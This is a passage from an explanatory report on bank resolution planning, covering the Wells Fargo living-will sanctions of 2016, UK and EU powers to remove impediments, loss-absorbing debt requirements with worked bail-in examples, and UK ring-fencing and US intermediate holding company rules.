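Wells Fargo had until 1 October 2016 to correct all three. In its resubmission, Wells Fargo (2016) stated that it believed it had done so. But in *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), released on 13 December, the Federal Reserve and FDIC accepted the bank's repairs to governance but not those to shared services or legal entities. The other four banks whose plans had failed in April had fixed their deficiencies.

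American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted* quotes the agencies' complaint that Wells Fargo had not included what it would consider when evaluating the size, interconnectedness and growth of its entities. A law review article, *The Long Journey to "Adequate"* (2017), adds that the company was still calling for "additional research and further assessments" before it applied the new criteria to its existing structure. Wells Fargo had improved its rules for organising itself but had not yet shown what they would change.

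The agencies immediately barred Wells Fargo from establishing new international bank entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. They also announced what would happen next.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | Joint rejection of the plan, with three deficiencies |
| 1 October 2016 | Deadline for the first revision |
| 13 December 2016 | Two deficiencies remain; bans on new international bank entities and non-bank acquisitions |
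| 31 March 2017 | Deadline for the second revision; if it was inadequate, the agencies would cap non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their level on 30 September 2016 |
| 24 April 2017 | Agencies find the remaining deficiencies cured and lift the bans |
| 13 December 2018 | Earliest date on which the agencies could have ordered sales |

Wells Fargo submitted its second revision in March. The Federal Reserve and FDIC ended the restrictions a little over four months after they began (*Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017). The agencies never imposed the asset cap. They found no deficiencies in the company's next full plan, according to a December statement from Wells Fargo (2017).

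The sanction was well chosen. Wells Fargo could not show how its existing companies would be separated, so the agencies barred it from adding certain new ones, which kept the problem from growing. The ban was a real constraint on a company that had been making acquisitions. American Banker reports that it had bought a financing business in Australia and New Zealand that August and an investment manager in October. But depositors and borrowers could carry on as before, and the company was unlikely to fail because it could not make an acquisition. Regulators can impose a penalty like that without fear of causing the failure they are preparing for. A sudden order to sell a large business would be riskier, because buyers would know that the company had to sell and lenders might wonder what else was wrong.

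It is less clear how much the sanction contributed to Wells Fargo fixing its deficiencies. The bank was already facing a scandal over roughly two million fake accounts, which had led to its chief executive's departure. The scandal gave the new management a strong reason to avoid another public failure, although a senior official told reporters that it had not affected the agencies' decision. Wells Fargo had also fixed one deficiency before any sanction applied.

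The agencies also asked for things that were fairly easy to provide: a map of shared services, detailed information on the regional units and clearer criteria for legal entities. These are useful preparations, but they are much easier for a bank than selling a profitable division. The case shows that a moderate penalty with a published next step can be enough to get serious planning work done. It is weak evidence that the same escalating steps would make a bank accept a reorganisation that threatened its business model. The process was also slow. More than two years passed between the warning of November 2014 and the cure, and a forced sale could not have come until two years and eight months after the plan's rejection.

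### Formal orders in the UK and the EU

The Bank of England routinely uses part of section 3A to set banks' requirements for loss-absorbing debt by direction (Bank of England, 2025), as the 2014 Order requires. It published the latest requirements on 16 April 2026, according to its policy page (Bank of England, 2016).

The IMF's *Select Issues in Financial Safety Net Arrangements and Financial Crisis Preparedness* (March 2022) reported that the UK had not yet used its power to order a bank to remove a substantive impediment. Neither the first public assessment of the major banks, which came later, nor the one in 2024 found a substantive impediment, so neither could have started the formal procedure.

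There is thus no public sign that the Bank of England has ever used section 3A to order a bank to change its legal structure or operations. The Bank can choose whether to publish its directions, so it may have issued such an order privately since 2022, particularly to a smaller bank. A secret order to one of the eight major banks is harder to reconcile with the published assessments.

The EU's record is similar. The Single Resolution Board, which plans for the failure of the largest banks in the euro area, has a comparable power to remove impediments. In January 2021, the European Court of Auditors found that the board had not yet determined that any bank had a substantive impediment, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECA special report resolution planning in the SRM* (2021). The board had chosen to proceed step by step, starting with potential impediments. Agence Europe's *European Court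 of Auditors identifies shortcomings in bank resolution planning* reports that the auditors considered this contrary to the rules, and Sven Giegold, then a member of the European Parliament, argued that leaving important powers unused undermined the board's credibility. The gradual approach seems to have produced results. In its assessment for 2025, the board found banks close to meeting its expectations, although A&O Shearman's *SRB resolvability assessment of banking union banks in 2025* (2026) notes that some gaps remain. The published results don't show whether formal orders would have closed those gaps sooner.

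### How supervisors get changes without orders

Most changes come about through ordinary supervision. The Bank of England says it works with banks before, during and between assessments to deal with the problems it finds. Officials tell a bank what worries them, agree on what it will do and check the work later. They also send guidance to the whole sector, such as Smith's February letter about the timed tests.

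Publishing shortcomings puts more pressure on banks. In 2024 Standard Chartered was the only major British bank with a published shortcoming, and outlets including the Irish broadcaster RTÉ named it. A shortcoming carries no fine and starts no legal procedure, but the bank's finance director may have to explain to investors why every other major bank did better.

When officials are unsure whether a bank has described itself accurately, they can commission a report by a "skilled person", an outside specialist such as an accountant or consultant. The report may show that a system works or give the authority detailed evidence that the bank must fix it. The Bank of England can also ask the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to act. One of the PRA's basic rules already requires firms to prepare for their own orderly resolution, so the PRA can demand improvements without anyone using section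 3A.

These methods suit an authority with limited staff. According to the IMF, the Bank of England had resolution plans for around 400 firms, while its Resolution Directorate had the equivalent of 87 full-time staff at the end of 2020. A contested direction could occupy several of them for months, whereas a supervisor can raise a routine problem in a meeting. Informal requests can also change as the authority and the firm learn more about the problem, without new notices and deadlines.

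However, the bank loses the protections of the formal procedure when officials only suggest a change. The officials do not have to show in writing that the change is proportionate, and a suggestion is not one of the three decisions that a bank can take to the Upper Tribunal. A bank that depends on the same officials for other approvals may comply with a request that would not have survived an appeal. Outsiders also rarely learn what the authority asked for or whether the bank did it.

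### A working threat or a reluctant regulator

One explanation for the lack of formal orders is that the threat of one is enough to make banks act. A British bank knows that the Bank of England must eventually issue a direction if the bank ignores a substantive impediment, and it would rather choose its own remedy early than have officials choose one for it. The American experience of 2016 supports this explanation, since four of the five banks whose plans had failed cured their deficiencies before any sanction applied, and the fifth did so after the mildest sanctions available. The fall in the number of major British banks with shortcomings is also consistent with it.

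The other explanation is that authorities avoid the findings that would oblige them to act. In the UK, the Bank of England has a duty to issue a direction only once it has formally determined that a substantive impediment exists. An official who wants to avoid a long dispute can call the problem a shortcoming and keep talking to the bank. The IMF saw a related risk in 2022. The Bank of England had publicly committed to Parliament to make the major banks resolvable by that year, which the IMF thought could create some pressure to make positive statements about them. It urged the Bank of England to keep its assessments highly independent and to scrutinise banks' own reports closely.

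The two explanations predict different responses when a bank refuses to co-operate. If the threat is real, the authority will escalate, as the US agencies did with Wells Fargo. If the authority is reluctant, it will keep giving the same weakness a mild grade in one assessment after another. There is no clear British case of either yet, because no major bank is publicly known to have refused a serious demand, and the two published rounds of assessment differed too much in method to show whether any particular weakness persisted.

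On balance, the American threat was credible in 2016 and 2017, because the agencies carried out part of it and the bank complied. It may be less credible now, because the agencies raised doubts about American Express's plan without grading them, and they cannot impose any of the escalating sanctions without a joint deficiency. The British threat is harder to judge because nobody has tested it. Neither the Bank of England nor the banks know how strictly the Upper Tribunal would apply the proportionality duty, or how long an appeal would keep a direction suspended. That uncertainty could make a bank more willing to settle, but it also gives officials a reason to settle.

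## Requirements on funding and loss-absorbing debt

The loss-absorbing debt that the Bank of England requires by direction must be the right kind, in the right amount, and issued by the right company in the group.

### Debt that an authority can write down

Most of a bank's debts are unsuitable for a bail-in. British law protects insured deposits from a write-down, and cancelling debts to other depositors, suppliers or payment systems would cause the disruption that resolution is meant to prevent. Long-term bonds are more suitable because their holders cannot demand early repayment. The UK requirement, MREL, therefore counts only a bank's capital and debt that meets certain conditions.

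Under the Bank of England's current policy, in force since January 2026, loss-absorbing debt must have at least a year to run before investors can demand repayment, because otherwise they might get their money out before the bank failed. A ten-year bond stops counting after nine years, so the bank has to keep issuing replacements. It also has to spread out the repayment dates, so that a few bad months in the bond market do not leave it with too little of this debt. The debt's value cannot depend on derivatives. If foreign law governs the debt, the bank normally needs an outside legal opinion that a British write-down would be effective. The bank needs approval to buy back its bonds if that would take it below its requirement.

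The bonds must also be subordinated, meaning their holders bear losses before the bank's ordinary creditors. Suppose £33 billion of bonds rank equally with £67 billion of large deposits and other everyday debts, and losses of £10 billion reach these creditors. In an insolvency, each would lose 10%, so the bondholders would lose £3.3 billion. If the authority instead spares the depositors and other creditors and puts the whole £10 billion on the bondholders, the bondholders are £6.7 billion worse off than in insolvency, and British law entitles them to compensation for the difference. Holders of subordinated bonds would have lost the full £10 billion in insolvency anyway, so they have no such claim.

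A bond's terms can state that it is subordinated, but large groups mostly subordinate their bonds by having the parent company issue them. The parent's main asset is its investment in the operating banks. If one of those banks fails, its depositors and suppliers have first claim on its assets, and the parent and its bondholders get what remains. This works well only if the parent has few other creditors, so the Bank of England limits the parent's other liabilities to 5% of its loss-absorbing resources. Building societies belong to their members and may be unable to have a parent company, so those with a bail-in strategy subordinate the debt by contract or statute.

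### How much a bank needs

The Bank of England sets a bank's minimum requirement for own funds and eligible liabilities (MREL) by adding two amounts. The loss absorption amount covers the losses that cause the failure and generally equals the bank's minimum capital requirement. The recapitalisation amount restores the bank's capital afterwards. For a bail-in bank, this normally also equals the minimum capital requirement, because the bank has to meet the conditions of its licence when it reopens. Such a bank's MREL is therefore usually twice its minimum capital requirement. Banks also hold buffers, which are extra capital for bad times, but cannot count the same equity towards both buffers and MREL.

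A hypothetical bank has assets of £800 billion. Regulators weight assets by risk, so a mortgage usually counts for less than an unsecured business loan. The bank's risk-weighted assets come to £300 billion. Its minimum capital requirement is 11% of that, or £33 billion. It must therefore have twice that amount in total, £66 billion, which is 22% of its risk-weighted assets.

The bank meets the first £33 billion with £20 billion of shareholders' equity, £6 billion of Additional Tier 1 (bonds with no fixed repayment date, which take losses after the shareholders) and £7 billion of Tier 2 (long-term subordinated debt). It meets the second £33 billion with bonds that rank just above the Tier 2 debt. After using up its buffers, the bank loses another £33 billion.

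| £ billion | Before the loss | Written off | Converted into shares | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' equity | 20 | 20 | – | 33 |
| Additional Tier 1 | 6 | 6 | – | 0 |
| Tier 2 | 7 | 7 | – | 0 |
| Bail-in bonds | 33 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Deposits and other debts | 734 | 0 | 0 | 734 |
| Total, equal to assets | 800 | 33 | 33 | 767 |

The old shareholders and the holders of Additional Tier 1 and Tier 2 lose everything. The bondholders exchange their £33 billion of bonds for all the shares in a bank with £33 billion of equity, and the depositors lose nothing. If risk-weighted assets are still £300 billion, the bank's capital is again 11% of them.

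The bondholders may still lose a lot. If the stock market values the reopened bank at half its book equity, their shares are worth £16.5 billion. Giving shares to American bondholders can also raise problems under US securities law, which became an issue in the Credit Suisse case in 2023.

The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the bank had lost £40 billion, the authority would have had to write off £7 billion of the bonds, leaving only £26 billion to convert. Capital would then be about 8.7% of risk-weighted assets, £7 billion below the minimum. The example is harsh in assuming that the bank loses all its capital, because authorities try to step in before that happens. Smith's guidance for the Bank of England's current tests tells banks to assume that their ordinary equity does not fall to zero. But even a successful bail-in would leave this bank with no bail-in bonds and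 no buffers, so it would be poorly protected against a second failure until it had rebuilt both.

### How losses move up from a subsidiary

Losses usually arise in a subsidiary, but the parent issues the bonds, so the parent uses part of the money it raises to buy shares and debt from each important subsidiary that the Bank of England can write down or convert. The amount of these that a subsidiary must have is its internal MREL. The Bank of England generally sets it above the subsidiary's minimum capital requirement if the subsidiary accounts for more than 5% of the group's risk-weighted assets, operating income or leverage exposure (roughly, its total assets without risk weights). It can also do so for a smaller subsidiary that is important to the group's critical functions.

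The Bank of England first works out what the subsidiary would need if it went through resolution by itself. It then multiplies this by a scalar, normally between 75% and 90%. In a simple group with one main subsidiary, the scalar is 100%.

Suppose the group in the example consists of a parent, a retail bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets and an investment bank with £100 billion, and each bank has a minimum capital requirement of 11%. The retail bank's MREL would be £44 billion if it stood alone. At a scalar of 90%, its internal MREL is £39.6 billion, made up of £22 billion of capital and £17.6 billion of debt it owes to the parent.

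The retail bank then loses £17 billion on mortgages, and its capital falls to £5 billion. The Bank of England converts the £17.6 billion of internal debt into shares, raising the retail bank's capital to £22.6 billion, just above its minimum. The parent still owns the retail bank, but its investment is worth £17 billion less, and the group's capital has fallen from £33 billion to £16 billion. The Bank of England restores the group's capital by converting £17 billion of the parent's bonds into shares, after the more junior investors have taken their losses. The parent's outside investors have borne the loss on the mortgages, and the retail bank has stayed out of resolution.

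### Placing money in advance or keeping it flexible

The parent in the example has £66 billion of loss-absorbing resources. It can keep whatever it does not place in the two banks and use it to support whichever one needs it. The Bank of England calls this money surplus MREL and expects it to be readily available, with no legal or operational barrier to moving it. A lower scalar for the retail bank leaves the parent with more surplus MREL.

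| £ billion | Retail bank at 90% | Retail bank at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in the retail bank | 39.6 | 33.0 |
| Placed in the investment bank, at 75% | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Left at the parent | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| Extra needed if the retail bank loses 17 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Extra needed if the investment bank loses 17 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

With a scalar of 90%, the retail bank can survive a £17 billion loss without further help, but the parent is £1.6 billion short if the investment bank loses the same amount. With a scalar of 75%, the parent can restore either bank, but it has to move £6 billion into the retail bank after the loss. The group has the same total in both cases.

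Flexible money is more useful when nobody knows where the losses will arise, but only if the parent can move it in time. In a crisis, regulators elsewhere may want the money for the subsidiary in their own country, and the parent's directors may hesitate to send cash to a bank that is losing money. If the parent has already lent the surplus to the investment bank for five years, it also cannot easily use that money to rescue the retail bank. Regulators responsible for a foreign subsidiary therefore tend to want more money in place there in advance. The Bank of England hopes that greater trust between national authorities will eventually allow lower scalars.

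The scalar matters most for ring-fenced banks. UK law makes the largest groups keep their core retail banking in a company separate from most investment banking. According to HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), five groups have such banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. The Bank of England starts from a scalar of 90% for a ring-fenced bank, or for the company at the top of its part of the group, so that the bank depends as little as possible on the rest of the group. It will accept a lower scalar if the wider group has enough money that it can deploy quickly.

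In February, Smith told the banks that the Bank of England would review this scalar in the second half of 2026 and consider whether resources elsewhere in these groups had become easier to deploy. In May, HM Treasury included the review in a wider package of changes to ring-fencing, aiming to have the "appropriate amount" in place at the ring-fenced bank.

There is a reasonable case for a lower scalar. The Bank of England would usually be responsible for both the parent and the ring-fenced bank, so mistrust between countries is a weaker reason to place the money in the ring-fenced bank in advance. But the ring-fenced bank holds millions of people's current accounts, and a shortfall there would do more damage than a similar one in a trading business. A group that wants a lower scalar should be able to show in a timed exercise that it can move the money over a weekend.

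### Cash during a resolution

A bail-in brings in no cash, so a recapitalised bank could still run out of money within days of reopening. To prepare, a bank must estimate how much cash would leave each subsidiary, day by day and in each currency. Depositors withdraw money, short-term lenders decline to renew their loans, trading partners ask for more collateral, and payment systems may require payment in advance. The bank compares these outflows with each subsidiary's cash and the assets it could quickly sell or borrow against, excluding assets already pledged. It must then check whether a subsidiary with spare cash could legally transfer it to one that needs it.

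| £ billion, first month | Retail bank | Investment bank | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and assets that it can quickly turn into cash | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Expected outflows | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Surplus or gap | 15 | −10 | 5 |

In this invented case, the group has enough funding overall, but the investment bank would run out. Ring-fencing rules may limit how much the retail bank can lend to the investment bank. The shortfall may also be in dollars while the surplus is in pounds. A forecast for the whole group would not show either problem.

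The Federal Reserve and the FDIC separated two questions in their 2019 guidance to the eight largest US groups. The first was how much cash each important subsidiary would need to get through at least thirty days of stress, and whether the subsidiary already held that cash or the parent could readily supply it. The second was how much cash the subsidiaries would need after the parent had filed for bankruptcy. The answer to the second question also helps to decide when the parent should file. If the parent waits until the group has less cash than the subsidiaries will need, the plan fails even if the group has enough loss-absorbing debt.

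The Bank of England's current tests assume that a bank has already lost a lot of cash. Under Smith's guidance, banks must assume outflows larger or longer than those in their main internal stress test. They must also assume that they have already borrowed from the central bank and taken other steps that hurt their profits or their business. A bank in this position has probably pledged its best assets. It may still be able to borrow from the Bank of England during resolution, but only if it knows which of its remaining loans it can offer as collateral. Sorting through several hundred thousand mortgages for this purpose is best done before the bank is under stress.

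### The current minimums

The international standard for loss-absorbing debt, TLAC, applies to global systemically important banks, which the FSB names in an annual list. British and American regulators apply it differently. In each row of the table, the bank must meet whichever measure requires more money.

| Rule | Share of risk-weighted assets | Share of leverage exposure |
|---|---|---|
| International standard, global banks | 18% | 6.75% |
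| UK, global banks | Twice minimum capital, and at least 18% | Twice the leverage minimum, and at least 6.75% |
| UK, other bail-in banks | Twice minimum capital | 6.5%, if a leverage minimum applies |
| US, global banks | 18% | 7.5% |

Buffers are added on top of these minimums. The American figures come from a rule the Federal Reserve adopted in December 2016, which also sets a separate minimum for long-term debt. Measured against risk-weighted assets, that minimum is 6% plus a surcharge for the group's systemic importance. It is separate because a bank's equity may be nearly gone by the time it fails, while its bonds can still be converted into equity. In November 2025, US regulators eased the leverage-based parts of these requirements.

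The Bank of England's *Our approach to MREL disclosure* (2026) gives the requirements for individual British banks. A selection illustrates how the rules work.

| Bank | Minimum capital | MREL | MREL plus buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 12.8% of risk-weighted assets | 25.5% | 30.5% |
| Lloyds | 10.5% of risk-weighted assets | 21.0% | 25.3% |
| Yorkshire Building Society | 8.0% of risk-weighted assets | 16.0% | 20.5% |
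| Nationwide | 3.25% of leverage exposure | 6.50% | 7.54% |
| Standard Chartered | 3.25% of leverage exposure | 6.75% | 7.63% |

Yorkshire can have less than 18% because it is not a global bank. Standard Chartered is one, so it has to meet 6.75% even though twice its leverage minimum would be 6.5%. The Bank of England plans to stop publishing individual figures after this year. From 2027, the banks will have to disclose more themselves.

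The requirement now covers fewer banks. Until the end of 2025, the Bank of England chose between a transfer and a bail-in for banks with £15 billion to £25 billion in assets and expected larger banks to prepare for a bail-in. Those thresholds are now £25 billion and £40 billion. Leeds Building Society, Metro Bank and OSB Group have therefore moved from a bail-in strategy to a transfer strategy. Banks with a transfer strategy no longer need any loss-absorbing resources beyond their minimum capital.

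If one of these banks fails, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, the UK's deposit insurer, can provide the money to recapitalise it, which it raises from the industry. The change spares a medium-sized bank the cost of issuing bonds, but other banks may have to pay if it fails. This is sensible if the failed bank is likely to find a buyer, since few investors want a small bank's bonds. It is riskier for a bank near the top of the range, which would have fewer possible buyers and leave the industry with a larger bill. The Bank of England is supposed to choose a transfer strategy for a bank in this range only if it has reasonable grounds to think that no public money would be needed.

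Banks that become large enough to fall under the regime have years to comply. Investec has a bail-in strategy but currently has to meet only its minimum capital requirement. It must meet a higher interim requirement from January 2028 and the full requirement from January 2032. If it failed before 2032, the Bank of England might have much less debt to convert into equity than it would need for the bail-in.

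Further reductions may follow. In November, the Bank of England proposed changes that would lower the Tier 1 capital requirements of major UK banks by about 0.5% of risk-weighted assets in normal times, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026) reports that the minimum leverage ratio would fall from 3.25% to 3%, with a new buffer of 0.25% that regulators could release in bad times.

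This swap makes no difference to a bank's ordinary capital in normal times. But MREL is twice the minimum and excludes the buffer. If the formula stays the same, the leverage-based requirement for a lender such as Nationwide would fall from 6.5% to 6%. Standard Chartered would still have to meet the international floor of 6.75%. The Prudential Regulation Authority is also expected to consult on Pillar 2A, the part of minimum capital it sets for each bank individually. For a bank whose MREL is based on risk-weighted assets, each £1 billion cut in that minimum would reduce MREL by £2 billion.

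The doubling rule is simple, but it means that lower minimum capital also reduces the resources that make a bail-in credible, even though credible resolution was one of the Financial Policy Committee's reasons for accepting lower capital. Regulators could avoid this by setting the recapitalisation amount separately, based on how much capital investors would want to see in a bank that had just failed.

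### What the debt costs

Bail-in bonds cost a bank more than deposits because investors want to be paid for the risk of losing their money. Between 2010 and 2019, retail deposits were about 0.7 percentage points cheaper than wholesale funding (money from professional investors), according to research on ring-fenced banks cited by HM Treasury. At that rate, the £33 billion of bonds in the example would cost £231 million a year more than the same amount of deposits. Raising the retail bank's scalar from 75% to 90% would cost about £46 million a year if the extra £6.6 billion from the parent replaced deposits.

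These sums only indicate the scale, because the research did not measure the effect of MREL. The true cost could be higher, since bail-in bonds are riskier than most wholesale funding. It could also be much lower, because a large bank would issue some long-term bonds even without a rule, and its other lenders may accept less interest if bondholders take losses before they do.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes a comparable trade-off for capital. Higher requirements raise borrowing costs for households and businesses, but they also make crises less likely and less expensive. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee set a benchmark of around 13% of risk-weighted assets for Tier 1 capital. The same reasoning applies to bail-in debt, except that some of the increase in banks' borrowing costs may reflect the loss of a public subsidy. Before these rules, investors lent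 cheaply to large banks partly because they expected a government rescue. If they now charge more because they expect to bear the losses, the bank's costs rise, but taxpayers no longer subsidise its borrowing.

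## Requirements on legal entities and group structure

A large bank is legally a collection of companies, sometimes thousands of them. Bail-in debt can restore the bank's capital, but the authority may still need to sell or close parts of the group. That is difficult when the companies don't match the group's lines of business.

Banking groups accumulate companies for ordinary reasons. A bank that buys a rival often keeps the rival's companies, because closing one means moving its contracts, pensions and lawsuits elsewhere. Some countries require foreign banks to set up a local company. Banks create other companies for tax reasons, and usually create a new one for each batch of mortgage-backed bonds they sell. Managers run the group by business line rather than by company, so a salesperson in London may arrange a trade that the group records in a New York company and hedges through another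 in Frankfurt.

While a group is healthy, spreading one business across several companies causes little trouble, since head office controls them all. In a failure, the boundaries between companies matter, because creditors' claims and regulators' licences apply to particular companies, and whoever buys a company's shares gets everything it owns and owes. If those companies also do other things, nobody can sell the business simply by selling shares.

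### One card business in two structures

An invented group has a credit card business with £9 billion of loans. The table shows the group before and after a reorganisation.

| | Company | Owner | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Main bank | Outside shareholders | Deposits, mortgages, trading, £5 billion of card loans, the card staff |
| Before | Acquired company | Main bank | £4 billion of card loans, £3 billion of aircraft leases |
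| Before | Irish company | Main bank | Card brand and software licence |
| After | Holding company | Outside shareholders | Shares in the companies below; it also issues the bail-in bonds |
| After | Retail bank | Holding company | Deposits and mortgages |
| After | Investment bank | Holding company | Trading |
| After | Cards company | Holding company | All £9 billion of card loans, the staff, the brand and the licence |
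| After | Leasing company | Holding company | £3 billion of aircraft leases |

The group then fails because of trading losses, and the authority wants to sell the card business. In the old structure, no buyer would take the main bank's shares, because the trading losses come with them. Somebody has to separate £5 billion of card loans from the bank's other assets and work out which staff go with them. The buyer could get the other £4 billion by buying the acquired company, but would have to take the aircraft leases too. The software licence is in Ireland, and the supplier may object to a transfer. British law lets the authority move selected assets by legal order without asking every cardholder for consent. But officials still have to know what to put in the order, and an Irish court may have to recognise it.

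In the new structure, the buyer buys the shares of the cards company. The customers' contracts, the staff and the licence stay with the company, which already has its own accounts for the buyer to inspect. The buyer still needs regulators' approval, has to replace any money the rest of the group had lent to the business, and may depend on the seller's computers for a while. Even so, people could plausibly agree this sale over a weekend.

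The reorganised group has five companies and the old one had three, so the number of companies is a poor measure of how hard a group is to resolve. Closing dormant companies helps, but giving each remaining company a clear purpose matters more.

### A parent that only holds shares and issues debt

The Bank of England can order a group to set up a holding company at its top. In the old structure above, the top company is itself a bank, so a bail-in would have to be applied to the same company that holds the deposits. A separate holding company makes single point of entry resolution possible.

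Adding a new parent company achieves little unless its subsidiaries can pass their losses up to it. The Bank of England gives the example of a parent whose loans to its subsidiaries are subject to set-off, which lets each side deduct what it is owed from what it owes. If the parent has lent a subsidiary £10 billion and owes it £4 billion, set-off would leave only £6 billion of the loan to absorb the subsidiary's losses.

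The change costs more for an established bank than for a new one. Shareholders have to exchange their shares for shares in the new parent, and the bank has to replace its old bonds with bonds from the parent, usually as the old ones fall due. Investors may ask for more interest on the new bonds because the subsidiaries' creditors are paid before them.

### Criteria for companies and businesses ready for sale

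American regulators use the term "legal-entity rationalisation" for tidying up a group's structure. Their 2019 guidance tells the eight largest US groups to adopt written criteria for which companies they have and what each one does. The criteria should make it easier to get capital and cash to important subsidiaries, protect the insured bank from risks elsewhere in the group and make it possible to sell or close particular businesses. They need to be specific enough to decide actual cases. For example, "no company may hold both card loans and leases" would have prevented the muddle in the acquired company, whereas "keep the structure as simple as practicable" would not. Vague criteria were one reason the agencies rejected Wells Fargo's plans.

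Rationalising legal entities takes management time and can trigger taxes when assets move between companies, but some of the work may pay for itself. JD Supra's *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty* argues that it can bring capital and operational benefits, though this is a consultancy's view and no figures are given. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the FDIC's June proposal would stop requiring insured banks to explain how they decide which of their companies are important enough to plan for.

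Under the 2019 guidance, the largest groups should also identify businesses they could sell in a crisis, often called objects of sale. A group should be able to quickly fill a data room for buyers with separate financial statements for the business, a valuation and an account of its legal risks. In the UK, the Bank of England can order changes so that a business line could keep operating, close down or be sold after a bail-in. These preparations shorten a sale but can't guarantee a buyer. The most saleable business may also be the group's main earner, so selling it could leave the group weaker.

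### Ring-fencing in the UK

British law prescribes a particular boundary within banking groups, beyond setting criteria. A ring-fenced bank holds the deposits of individuals and small businesses, and the law bars it from most trading on its own account and from lending to many kinds of financial firm. Other companies in the group do the investment banking. The ring-fenced bank needs its own capital and cash, and at least half its board, excluding the chair, must be independent.

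The regime applies to banks with more than £35 billion of core deposits, which are broadly the deposits of individuals and small businesses. The government raised this threshold from £25 billion in February 2025. A retail-focused bank above the threshold is exempt if its trading assets are below 10% of its Tier 1 capital, unless it belongs to a global systemically important bank.

The Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022), which the Treasury commissioned and Keith Skeoch chaired, documented how banking groups separated their businesses. Seven groups had to comply by January 2019, and they chose different structures. Barclays created a small ring-fenced bank and kept a larger one outside for its international and investment banking business. Lloyds and NatWest, which mostly serve British households and companies, put most of their business inside the ring-fence. Santander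 UK moved most of its corporate and investment banking to a British branch of its Spanish parent.

| Cost to all the banks | Banks' estimates | Treasury forecast in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the ring-fence | £2.9 billion | £0.5–3 billion |
| Each year afterwards | £1.5 billion | £1.8–3.9 billion |

About £0.5 billion of the annual cost was for operations, and the other £1 billion included lost business, extra capital and less efficient use of collateral. The Skeoch review treats these totals as indicative because the banks supplied the estimates and had trouble separating the cost of ring-fencing from that of other work. Even as rough figures, they show that dividing seven banking groups along a line fixed in law cost billions. The work also took years, and nobody could have done it during a crisis.

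Other countries have been less prescriptive. According to the Skeoch review, the Swiss regulator required Credit Suisse and UBS to show that they could keep their most important functions running in a resolution. Both responded by moving their Swiss domestic business into separate companies with their own capital, cash and service providers. Germany requires separation only above certain levels of trading. No bank there has had to separate, because all of them stayed below those levels or gave up the business, so a structural rule can change a bank's activities as well as its structure.

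### The reforms of 2026

The British government has decided to keep the ring-fence but loosen it. In July, HM Treasury published details of an allowance that would let a ring-fenced bank do currently prohibited business, up to 10% of its credit-risk-weighted assets. The Treasury's earlier review estimated the potential new financing across all the banks at up to £80 billion.

On the same day, the PRA's *CP10/26* (2026) proposed deleting the rules that stop a ring-fenced bank from regularly receiving services from the rest of its group unless a dedicated service company provides them. Banks had complained that the ring-fenced bank and the rest of the group could not share junior lawyers or property management. The PRA argues that newer rules on keeping services running in a resolution now serve the same purpose more flexibly.

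| Reform | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deposit threshold of £35 billion | In force since February 2025; next review in 2028 |
| Allowance for prohibited business | Consultation closed in September; final regulations due in 2027 |
| Deletion of the shared-services rules | Consultation closed in October; final policy due in 2027 |
| Freedom for the PRA to drop ring-fencing rules that duplicate others | In a bill before Parliament |
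| Cheaper lending from the ring-fenced bank to the rest of its group | Rejected by the government in May |

UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that the bill had passed the House of Lords and was still in the Commons on 27 November. The bill would also correct the assumption in current law that a failed company outside the ring-fence would enter insolvency. The HM Treasury review explains that this assumption is outdated because resolution is now more likely.

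### Intermediate holding companies in the US

American rules group a foreign bank's subsidiaries by country rather than by type of business. A foreign bank might once have owned its US broker and its US bank through different companies abroad, leaving no single American company with the capital to support both. In 2014 the Federal Reserve required foreign banks with at least $50 billion of US assets outside their branches to put their US subsidiaries under one intermediate holding company, and it kept that threshold when it revised its standards in 2019. Branches stay outside the holding company because they are legally part of the foreign bank.

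An intermediate holding company can issue loss-absorbing debt to its foreign parent, so US losses move up to the parent much as they do in a British group. If the parent can't or won't help, the American authorities have one company to deal with. The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Foreign Banking Organizations*, which led to the 2019 revision, proposed matching the strictness of the rules to each foreign bank's risk. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) reports a further proposal to state explicitly that intermediate holding companies must follow the capital rules as American ones do. The intermediate holding companies would have to recalculate their capital ratios and some of their loss-absorbing requirements.

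The main drawback for the foreign bank is that it can no longer freely use the US company's capital elsewhere. If every country where a bank operates imposed the same requirement, the bank would need a separate reserve in each.

### Protection or trapped capital

Bankers call this the problem of trapped capital. If either of two subsidiaries might need an extra £10 billion, but almost certainly not both at once, their group needs £10 billion in reserve when it can move money freely between them and £20 billion when it can't. The objection applies to cash as well as capital, and in the British debate it has mostly been about cash.

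The five largest ring-fenced banks had £120 billion of cash and similar assets above their own internal targets in September 2021, three times the level before the pandemic, according to the Skeoch review. Banks told HM Treasury in its recent review that they could use such surpluses more productively outside the fence. The law already lets ring-fenced banks lend to the rest of their group on commercial terms, but they must hold capital against the loans, and some banks wanted to drop that requirement. The government refused because the ring-fenced bank and the rest of the group would come to depend on each other's money, which would make it harder to keep core services going if either failed. The banks were divided, and some worried that depositors would lose confidence in the fence.

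The £120 billion is weaker evidence of trapped money than it looks, because households saved unusually large amounts during the pandemic, and banks and building societies without a ring-fence also had surpluses. The Skeoch review found that ring-fencing had at most a minor effect on mortgage pricing and no material effect on the supply or price of business loans. However, the regime had been running for only three years, and low interest rates may have hidden some of the cost.

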